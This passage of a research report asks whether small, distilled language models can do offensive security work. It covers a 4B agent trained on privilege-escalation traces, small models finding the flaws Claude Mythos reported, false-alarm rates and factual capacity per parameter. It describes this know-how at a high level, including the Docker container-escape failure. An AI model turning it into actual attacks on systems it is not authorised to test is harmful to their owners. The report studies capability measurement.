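$$\hat{P}(H \le r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{H_i \le r\}$$

The main results use $r = 20$. The test had 12 scenarios from an earlier benchmark, which two professional penetration testers had judged representative. Each model attempted every scenario 10 times, for 120 runs per model.

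The researchers wrote programs that generate misconfigured training machines from ten families of weakness, with new names, passwords and file locations each time. They removed every specific value that appears in the 12 test scenarios and scanned the training data to confirm that none remained. Ten of the test scenarios belong to families used in training. The eleventh has no close counterpart in training, but the base model could already solve it. The twelfth belongs to a family the researchers withheld from training.

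The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion total and 13 billion active parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). It attempted the generated machines, and Normann and colleagues kept 2,000 successful traces, 200 from each family. The traces averaged 8,751 tokens, for a total of about 17.5 million, half of what Ma needed to improve a student model at programming through distillation.

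After supervised fine-tuning on these traces, the researchers trained the student with reinforcement learning on newly generated machines. It received a reward of 1 for reaching root and −1 for failing, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for finishing quickly. The researchers made all their choices using separate generated machines and ran the 12 test scenarios only at the end.

The two training stages cost about $121 in rented computing. This excludes the cost of collecting the traces, running the experiments that led to the final design, and pretraining the base model.

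### What each stage added

| Model | Total parameters | Root within 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4B | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation | 4B | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning | 4B | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | 51.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 285B | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not public | 100 |

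Imitation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the student and its teacher, and reinforcement learning raised that to 90 per cent. On this benchmark, the agent came within 7 points of a frontier model and beat every other model in the study that fits on a single consumer graphics card.

The base model already succeeded in two-fifths of the runs, and its score depended heavily on its instructions. In a later check with 240 new runs for each version of the instructions, it succeeded in 42.1 per cent of runs with detailed guidance and 21.7 per cent with a bare statement of the task. The trained agent scored between 88.3 and 91.7 per cent whichever version it received. Part of what it learned was therefore a procedure that good instructions can partly supply. With its original instructions, the agent scored 90.0 per cent in this check, which suggests that its earlier score of 93.3 per cent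 is slightly too high.

After imitation training, the student solved most scenarios in at least nine runs out of ten, but was unreliable on two from families it had practised. In one it tried too few candidate passwords, and in the other it often ran out of rounds before finishing a procedure with several steps. Reinforcement learning, which made the student deal with its own mistakes, fixed both problems.

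Normann and colleagues trained the agent with four versions of the reward. Under all four, its success rate on the generated test machines peaked at 87 to 90 per cent within the first 400 training steps, then fell to between 75 and 87 per cent by step 1,000. Success on the training machines stayed high because the agent was overfitting, or learning habits specific to those machines. Test success ended lowest under the two versions that gave a bonus for using fewer rounds. These versions often led the agent to try a familiar trick in its first round, before it had evidence that the trick would work.

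Training also made the agent fast. Within five rounds it reached root in 78.3 per cent of runs, compared with 66.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. But the agent had trained on nearly every kind of weakness in the test, while Claude had no such training for the test. Rounds are also an imperfect measure of speed, since a model can issue many commands in one round.

The teacher failed one run and Claude failed none, so the benchmark can't measure how much more capable either is than the student. On harder machines, the student's score could fall far below Claude's while Claude's barely changed.

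### Why full reasoning taught best

Before choosing the 2,000 traces, Normann and colleagues prepared six versions of them. In three versions, the teacher worked only from what it could observe on the machine. In the other three, it also had an answer key, which they removed before training the student. Each group had one version with the teacher's full reasoning, one with a shorter rewrite by the teacher, and one with only the commands. The table gives each student's success rate before any reinforcement learning, over 500 runs on generated machines that are different from those in the 12 test scenarios.

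| Reasoning kept | Teacher with answer key (%) | Teacher without answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| Shortened | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| Full | 65.2 | 73.2 |

Full reasoning from a teacher without the key scored highest, 8 points above the next-best option. Among that teacher's traces, shortened reasoning scored barely higher than no reasoning, and full reasoning scored 15 points higher than shortened reasoning. OpenAI also found that exact traces worked better than summaries.

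A teacher with the answer key can go straight to the weakness, so its traces contain little searching and few recoveries from dead ends. The student has no key, so it needs to learn both. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, isolated this effect in mathematics by training a 7B reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 slipped from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent when it had written the solutions unaided, but fell to 20.2 per cent when it had written them with a correct solution in view.

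Every solution in both sets was correct, but the guided ones averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000. In a separate sample, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared about 9 times per guided answer and 183 times per unaided one. Kim and colleagues argue that these expressions of doubt help a model detect when its approach is wrong. A model trained to sound certain sticks with its first approach, which works only if it has already learned the answer.

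*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a 2026 review of self-distillation, similarly concludes that the more a hint presupposes the solution, the riskier it is to train on the result. But hints can still be useful. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains one model simultaneously as a teacher that sees the hints and a student that doesn't. The hints came from the actions of frontier agents whose reasoning was hidden, and the paper reports that the student learned from them effectively.

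The Linux experiment is weaker evidence against answer keys than it appears in the table. Normann and colleagues turned off extended thinking when the teacher had the key and left it on when the teacher didn't, so the 8-point difference could come from richer reasoning as much as from the missing key. The comparison between full and shortened reasoning doesn't have this problem.

Full reasoning was also not very long here, adding about 1,400 tokens to the average trace from the teacher without the key. Most of the remaining text was commands and their output. The finding that students with 3B parameters or fewer learn poorly from long traces came from mathematics, where the reasoning ran to thousands of tokens without interruption, so the two results don't conflict.

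The table gives a rough idea of how much protection a company gets from hiding its model's reasoning. A student trained on commands alone scored 56.4 per cent instead of 73.2, so it still learned a good deal. Some of the loss might have been recoverable, since Normann and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on that student. Hiding reasoning would have made no difference in this case, because the teacher was an open model whose reasoning anyone can read.

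### The family it never practised

The withheld family involves Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The finished agent solved all 11 other scenarios in every run, but solved the Docker scenario in only 2 of 10 runs. Allowing 60 rounds instead of 20 raised this to 3. Gemma 4 31B, which received none of this training, solved it in all 10 runs, as did Claude.

The most informative result in the study is the agent's 20 per cent score on the one scenario from an unfamiliar family. It scored 100 per cent on the other eleven, which brought its average to 93.3. If half the scenarios had come from unfamiliar families of equal difficulty, the average would have been 60. For the practised families, the test used new machines but familiar types of mistake. The agent has therefore shown that it can apply a known method to new details, which takes more than memorising answers but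 much less than general skill at the task.

In every failed run, the agent noticed that it had access to Docker. It usually became administrator inside a container, but it failed to gain control of the machine itself. It then spent its remaining rounds repeating the same steps and testing passwords.

Normann and colleagues think the base model probably lacks specific knowledge about Docker. The training didn't supply it, and reinforcement learning tends to strengthen behaviour that a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the evidence usually given for this view. A model trained with reinforcement learning does better than its base model when both get a few attempts at each problem, but the base model often catches up when both get many. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a related pattern in mathematics, where the more often a base model could solve a problem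 within several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning.

This is only a tendency. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent built on a far larger model did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did with sixteen. If that is right, practice can sometimes extend what a model can do. But the *KARL* agent practised the kind of task it improved at, whereas the Linux agent never practised with Docker.

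The experiment doesn't establish that missing knowledge caused the failure, though that explanation is plausible. Gemma has nearly eight times as many parameters, comes from a different developer and had its thinking mode on, so its success could reflect better reasoning as well as better knowledge. The training may also have narrowed the agent's behaviour. Half of the families it practised involve finding or reusing passwords and keys, and it went back to testing passwords when it got stuck. Telling the agent the missing fact and running it again would help to separate these explanations, because success would mean that its reasoning was adequate and its knowledge was the problem.

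A 4B model might still learn this family if trained on it, since the student handled ten others after 200 examples of each plus practice. Its skill with those ten failed to transfer to the withheld family. With only one such family tested, nobody can say whether 2 out of 10 is typical.

### How much of security work this covers

Privilege escalation is one step in an attack. The agent starts with an account on the machine, so it doesn't have to break in. It looks for well-documented kinds of mistakes, mostly ones taught in training courses, and doesn't try to find unknown software bugs. Every test machine had a weakness to find, so the study doesn't measure how the agent behaves on a properly secured one.

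In earlier work on the same 12 scenarios, conventional automatic tools solved 8 to 25 per cent. A professional penetration tester with seven years' experience solved about 75 per cent, taking roughly five minutes on each. The tester had internet access and a free choice of tools but a different time limit, so the agent's higher score doesn't show that it is better than a professional, even at this task.

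Other small models have also done well on narrow tasks. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu et al., 2026) trained a 3B model to find which files in a real software project contain a known flaw, given only the flaw's general category. Like the Linux agent, it went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It scored close to GPT-5.5 and higher than open models more than 200 times its size. But its score, which combines the share of its named files that were correct with the share of all correct files that it named, was only 0.223 out of 1, so a small model can come close to a frontier model on a task because both still do it badly.

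A 4B model can also reproduce some known flaws without special training. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave models written descriptions of ten such flaws and asked them to produce an input that would crash the faulty program. Qwen3.5 4B, a later model than the one Normann and colleagues used, succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. Versions of the 27B models succeeded in 17 to 21. The 4B model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the harder four needed a 27B model.

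In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the model identified the right part of the program and the right cause. The failed runs broke down when the model had to turn a correct diagnosis into a working result. The Linux agent failed in the same way with Docker. A test that measures only whether a model can recognise a flaw will therefore overstate what a small model can do with it.

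### Do tools make up for size?

If the Linux agent failed because it didn't know a fact, a lookup tool might have helped. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that removing more than 30 per cent of a model's parameters damaged its recall of facts, but that it could still learn from examples in its prompt after losing 60 to 70 per cent. A small model might therefore use a fact well once a tool supplies it.

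*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on harmless questions. The teacher was Qwen2.5 32B, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The teacher answered factual questions and mathematics problems by searching a copy of Wikipedia and running short programs. The students trained on about 2,000 of its successful traces.

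Each step of a trace consists of a thought $r_t$, an action $a_t$ such as a search, and the result that the tool returns. For a question $x$, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_S(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, including earlier results. The sum leaves out the results themselves, because the student has to learn what to search for and not what the search will return.

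Kang and colleagues used four factual tests and four mathematics tests. Only one of each kind matched the training questions. The table shows averages of their published scores, in per cent. The students were scored without tools before distillation and with tools after it. The teacher had no extra training in either case.

| Model | Facts, no tools | Facts, tools | Mathematics, no tools | Mathematics, tools |
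|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B student | 7 | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| 1.5B student | 15 | 31 | 25 | 31 |
| 3B student | 25 | 36 | 34 | 37 |
| 32B teacher | 36 | 47 | 43 | 45 |

On factual questions, the 3B student with a search tool matched the 32B model answering from memory. When both models had tools, the 32B model led by 11 points, the same lead it had when neither did. In mathematics, tools helped the student only slightly, and it remained well behind the teacher even when the teacher had none.

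The comparison slightly favours the students because at each step they generated eight candidate actions, discarded any code that failed to run and kept the action with the most common result, while the teacher made a single attempt. The teacher was also far from the frontier even in 2025, so the study is about matching a medium-sized model.

Tools were of little use to the smallest models until they were trained to use them. Before distillation, giving the 3B model tools lowered its average over all eight tests from 29 to 21 per cent, and the 0.5B model fell from 11 to about 2. The programs they wrote often failed to run or used the wrong format. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, 2025) reports an even sharper contrast between untrained and trained models. When it had to search for itself, the 0.5B model answered 0.6 per cent of questions before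 training and 32.9 per cent after, compared with 35.3 per cent for its 3B teacher.

Much of that 55-fold increase came from learning the search procedure. When the researchers gave the untrained model the right passage and had it answer directly, it got 38.6 per cent of the questions right on one of the tests. It could already read an answer from a passage but couldn't conduct a search. Training also raised its reading score to 56.5 per cent, close to the teacher's 58.9.

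Kotoge and colleagues also found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. Imitation alone gave 29.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone gave 23.8 per cent, because a model that almost never succeeds has few successes to learn from. With a stronger starting model, reinforcement learning can help more than imitation. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning to write its own reusable tools scored 79.9 per cent on held-out tasks. Two 4B models distilled from larger teachers scored 63.2 and 65.8 per cent, although they also differed in how they made or used tools.

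Some tasks are easier to hand to a tool than others. *T1* (2025) proves that a model checking simple sums doesn't need to memorise any of them if it can call a calculator. Most searches are harder to delegate, because the model must identify what information is missing and recognise when a result is inadequate. Kang and colleagues found that smaller students searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer. On questions that require several documents, Kotoge and colleagues' student averaged 2.6 searches to its teacher's 1.6 but found the answer less often.

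## Small models and the bugs found by Claude Mythos

The Linux agent looked for familiar setup mistakes on machines that always contained one. Finding an unknown bug in a large program's source code is usually much harder. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, had found thousands of serious bugs of this kind. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners. AISLE, the security company where Stanislav Fort is chief scientist, replied that small, cheap models could spot some of the same bugs.

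*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. Anthropic gave Mythos a program and its source code on an isolated system, with a short request to find a vulnerability. Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the most promising, and could run the program to test suspected bugs. Another copy reviewed the bug reports to filter out trivial ones.

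AISLE's reply centred on two of the published flaws. One is a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system. The code makes the textbook mistake of copying data without checking that it fits. The other is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an outsider crash the machine, but only when several unlikely conditions coincide. A thousand Mythos runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

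### AISLE's test of eight models

Fort published the company's tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, told eight models what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 3.6 billion active parameters.

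AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing bugs, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. Fort's main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, is also an argument for AISLE's product. But he published the prompts and full transcripts, and others soon used them to find weaknesses in the test.

AISLE used GPT-OSS-20b without further training. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so it can't have memorised a flaw that FreeBSD made public in March 2026, and it can't have been distilled from Mythos. The result is evidence that part of Mythos's ability was already widely available, but not that distillation can transfer that ability. The test was also far easier than Mythos's search, because Fort had already picked the right function out of millions of lines of code.

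### Active and total parameters

GPT-OSS-20b is also well over the four-billion limit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a later AISLE paper, lists it at 21 billion total parameters. Fort usually specifies that 3.6 billion parameters are active, but at one point he calls it "a 3.6B-parameter model".

At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 10.5 GB, compared with 1.8 GB for a model with only 3.6 billion parameters in total. A device needs access to all of the model's sub-networks because each new token can use different ones.

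The total number of parameters also matters for knowledge. A sub-network that is idle for most tokens can still store facts that the model uses when a relevant token comes up, and statistical evidence, discussed below, links factual knowledge to total parameters. Finding bugs takes a lot of such knowledge, such as how an operating system defines its data, and a four-billion-parameter model has only about a fifth as many parameters to store it in.

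### The OpenBSD flaw and the corrected code

GPT-OSS-20b did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. It missed every part of the published explanation, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved. Only the larger GPT-OSS-120b recovered all of it.

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. The table also shows the grades he gave them on OpenBSD.

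| Model | Total parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the corrected code safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 117B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | Not public | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on corrected code, and critics cited this figure in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored perfectly on AISLE's original FreeBSD test.

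That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-OSS-20b, which explained the flaw correctly and worked out how much space was left for the data, but didn't recognise that the corrected code fixed it. The models' most common argument against the corrected code was that a certain value could be negative, which FreeBSD rules out by a definition in a different file. The models were not given that file, so they had to know the definition already or admit that they were unsure.

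### Recognising a bug and searching for one

False alarms matter much more in a search, because nearly all the code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious bug, and a model catches 90 per cent of the bugs but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe functions. It will report 9 real bugs and 999 false ones. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, a reviewer will need about 250 hours to find the 9 real bugs.

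In general, if a share $b$ of functions contain bugs, and the model flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the safe ones, the share of its reports that are real is

$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

| False-alarm rate | Real bugs reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Fort's tests don't provide a usable false-alarm rate for this calculation, because three runs on one function are far too few and recently corrected code is harder to judge than ordinary safe code. But even a model that correctly identified 99 per cent of safe functions as safe would report far more false bugs than real ones.

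Mythos seems to do much better. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos produced 23,019 candidate bugs across 281 projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 90.8 per cent to be real. The overall rate may be lower, since Anthropic sends the most serious reports for review first and nobody outside the company has checked the other 21,119. Mythos also benefits from being able to run the program, which exposes many false alarms.

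*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compares recognising a bug with searching for one. Semgrep gave five large models either the whole file containing a flaw or just the relevant function, eight times each. With the whole FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 never named the flaw as its main finding, although in seven attempts it reached the right function after first reporting a different bug. With the function alone, it named the flaw all eight times. On OpenBSD, it missed the flaw in all eight attempts with the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time with the function alone. Semgrep concluded that finding a bug is far harder than confirming one that someone else has found. Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because somebody had already chosen the file.

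### AISLE's scanner

A week after its first post, AISLE answered the complaint that it had shown the models where to look. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a program that sends every file in a codebase through the same three stages:

1. A model writes a briefing on what the file does and where it handles untrusted data.
2. With this briefing, the model looks for bugs.
3. The model reviews each suspected bug several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence, before a final review accepts or rejects it.

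Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Using GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarms about the corrected version in three runs. When the same model had answered in one step, it was wrong about the corrected function every time, so the extra reviews seem to have helped a lot. This is the best evidence for Fort's view that the system can make up for a weak model.

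He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of suspected bugs remained after the automatic reviews. AISLE used coding assistants to check the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one of them. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity was still under review. The scans and tests together cost less than $100.

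Unlike the first test, this was a real search, and it found new bugs. But Fort doesn't report what share of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and nobody checked most of the others. The kernel scan also used GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model whose size OpenAI has not published. Fort tested GPT-OSS-20b only on files he knew contained a bug. He doesn't report that the scanner found the published OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had already found.

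The scanner can let many false alarms through. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports an independent rerun on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner accepted 30 findings, of which 29 were false alarms and one was a real but different bug. With GPT-OSS-20b, it accepted 21 findings and again left out the known flaw, this time because the reviews disagreed about it.

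Both misses were partly due to chance. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant stages, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. An added stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate test, this stage kept the known flaw all five times. These results support Fort's point about the system, though a person still had to check the remaining findings.

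AISLE's larger test, HoF-Bench, uses 95 published vulnerabilities that the company itself had found. Simecek and colleagues gave ten models the right files, between one and seven for each bug, and ran each model four times. GPT-OSS-20b found 40 of the 95 and the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65. The median model found 81 per cent of the bugs in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C, the main language of operating-system kernels. On average, the models reported three or four findings for every known bug they found. But every task contained a known bug, so this ratio doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise in a mostly safe codebase. The smallest model of known size was GPT-OSS-20b, so HoF-Bench doesn't test the claim about models under four billion parameters either.

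AISLE also counted three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for itself and Mythos over roughly the same period, and Fort cites a Berkeley tally in which AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories. These counts reflect everything a company does, including its experts' work and the models it chooses. AISLE has used a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, so its totals are weak evidence about small models.

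Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Fort accepts that Mythos may be ahead of other models at this, and his tests didn't require any model to build an exploit.

### Models that are really under four billion

No published test has put a model under four billion parameters through AISLE's scanner. However, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave several such models a larger version of the test with corrected code. Their test used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a vulnerable function with its fixed version. Every model judged each function three times, and its majority answer counted.

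A model can get some pairs right by chance. If it flags each function with probability $p$, regardless of the code, it will get both answers right in a share $p(1-p)$ of pairs and both wrong in the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of pairs with both answers wrong from the share with both right, so that guessing scores zero and perfect judgement scores 100 points.

| Model | Total parameters | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Net score |
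|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | 18.0 | 14.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 8.6 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3B | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 3.8B | 11.5 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8B | 7.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 18.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27B | 24.7 | 4.2 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not public | 11.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
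| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not public | 17.7 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | Not public | 25.4 | 3.7 | 21.7 |

The models clearly under four billion parameters could hardly tell a vulnerable function from its corrected version. SmolLM3 flagged both versions as vulnerable in about 93 per cent of pairs. Qwen3 4B, right at the limit, did better and slightly outscored GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 itself flagged both versions in 82 per cent of pairs. Some pairs can't be decided without the surrounding code. As in the Antares test, a small model came close to a much stronger one because both did badly. Neither Mythos nor Astra was tested.

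Specialised training has had limited success. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that distillation raised the accuracy of most student models from around 50 per cent to around 60. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained without written reasoning learned what vulnerable code tends to look like, then flagged corrected code because it looked the same. Training with written reasoning made the models miss more real bugs.

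Gains on one test can also disappear on another. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4B model that scored 21.1 per cent on pairs from OpenVul, a benchmark that also judges the model's explanation. Ordinary Qwen3 4B scored 7.5 per cent and the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 scored 22.5 per cent. But on Cichoń and Dmitruk's own pairs, what appears to be the same trained model flagged nearly everything, so its net score was 3.2, below ordinary Qwen3 4B's 9.6.

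Small models may be more useful for deciding what to check first. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several as classifiers that answer yes or no without reasoning. It measured how often a model scored a vulnerable function higher than a safe one, where 50 per cent is chance. Four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters did so 67 to 77 per cent of the time when the safe code was unrelated, but only 54 to 62 per cent of the time when it was the corrected version of the same function. The 1.5B model, the best of the four against unrelated code, caught 73 per cent of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of safe ones. In the example of 10,000 functions, that would mean about 7 real bugs and 3,200 false alarms.

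De Wachter and colleagues therefore built a system in which conventional analysis picked out suspicious functions and a small model only ranked them. The model, Intern-Decision-4B, has 4.5 billion parameters despite its name. The system searched more than 4,000 open-source projects on three desktop machines and led to 187 confirmed memory-safety bugs. People and stronger coding agents did all the checking.

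The model's own contribution is hard to measure. In the projects that produced confirmed bugs, its ranking put 7.5 times as many of those bugs in the top ten as a random order would. But reviewers had started at the top of those rankings, so they were more likely to find bugs the model ranked highly. A fairer test used 75 known vulnerabilities from other projects. The model's ranking placed 16 of them among the first 25 functions to check, compared with about 11 for a random order.

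## How many facts fit in four billion parameters

Missing knowledge may explain some of the small models' failures, such as the Linux agent's trouble with Docker. A model without room for the facts it needs can't learn them from any teacher. A file of $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ forms, so it can represent at most $2^B$ different sets of facts. Four billion parameters of 16 bits each can therefore hold at most 64 billion bits. Trained models store far less than that, and researchers have had to measure how much.

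### Counting bits in invented biographies

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice among eight takes three. The information in real facts is hard to measure this way because nobody can list all the options. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people and choosing their attributes at random from lists of known length.

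| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

Each biography also gives the city where the person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines it. There are 160 million possible names, so identifying the 10 million in the dataset takes another $\log_2(160/10) = 4$ bits per person.

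A model gets partial credit for partial knowledge. If it knows nothing about a person's birth city, it gives the right one a probability of 1 in 200 and earns no bits. If it gives the right city a probability of 50 per cent, one bit of uncertainty remains and it earns the other 6.6. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{facts}})}{P}$$

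$N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes, so $\log_2 S_0$ is 47.6. The two $\ell$ terms are the model's average losses per person, in bits, on the name and on the attributes. The loss on the rest of the text doesn't count.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, starting from random weights, on descriptions of 10,000 to 10 million people. They used 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, so a model rarely saw the same paragraph twice. They counted each appearance of a fact, in any wording, as one exposure.

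After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Changing the number or width of the layers, or switching to the LLaMA or Mistral design, made little difference. When a dataset needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. After seeing each fact 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

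The models could also use most of what they stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, tested them on the other half, and found nearly the same capacity. But their earlier work had shown that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. A student model could have the same problem if each fact appears in only one of its teacher's answers.

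### Compression, experts and useless text

Most people who run a model on a phone use compressed weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, rounding the weights to 8 bits after training barely reduced the amount of knowledge stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, found a much bigger loss at 4 bits. They trained each model on more biographies than it could hold, and a 25-million-parameter model stored 1.72 bits per parameter. Rounding its weights to 8 bits left about 1.7, but rounding them to 4 bits left between 0.12 and 0.17, depending on the method. A model trained with 4-bit weights from the start stored 1.0 to 1.2. Four-bit weights can evidently hold a good deal of knowledge, and most of the loss comes from rounding the weights after training.

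Such losses do not always show up in ordinary measures of quality. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained models whose main weights could take only three values. With 25 million parameters, such a model stored 9 per cent as much as a full-precision model of the same size, yet its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was only 58 per cent higher. Unstable training caused part of the shortfall, and a different learning-rate schedule raised the figure to 24 per cent, but they did not explain the rest.

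With real facts, released models usually lose much less. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 9,696 factual questions. The model answered 63 per cent correctly at full precision, about the same at 8 bits, and 60 to 61 per cent at 4 bits. Accuracy fell more on less familiar facts. At 4 bits the model still named every capital city correctly, but its score on naming people's mothers fell from 39 per cent to between 32 and 34. One 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 73 to 25 per cent, but two others lost less than 3 points, so the first was probably converted badly. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's models already held as many facts as they could, which may be why they lost so much more to rounding.

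In mixture-of-experts models, storage depends mainly on total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 per cent of their parameters on each token. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, ordinary models stored 1.3 times as much per parameter as these models did. If only active parameters counted, ordinary models would have stored about 11 times as much. At the measured ratio of 1.3, GPT-OSS-20b, with 21 billion total parameters, could store about as many facts as an ordinary model with 16 billion.

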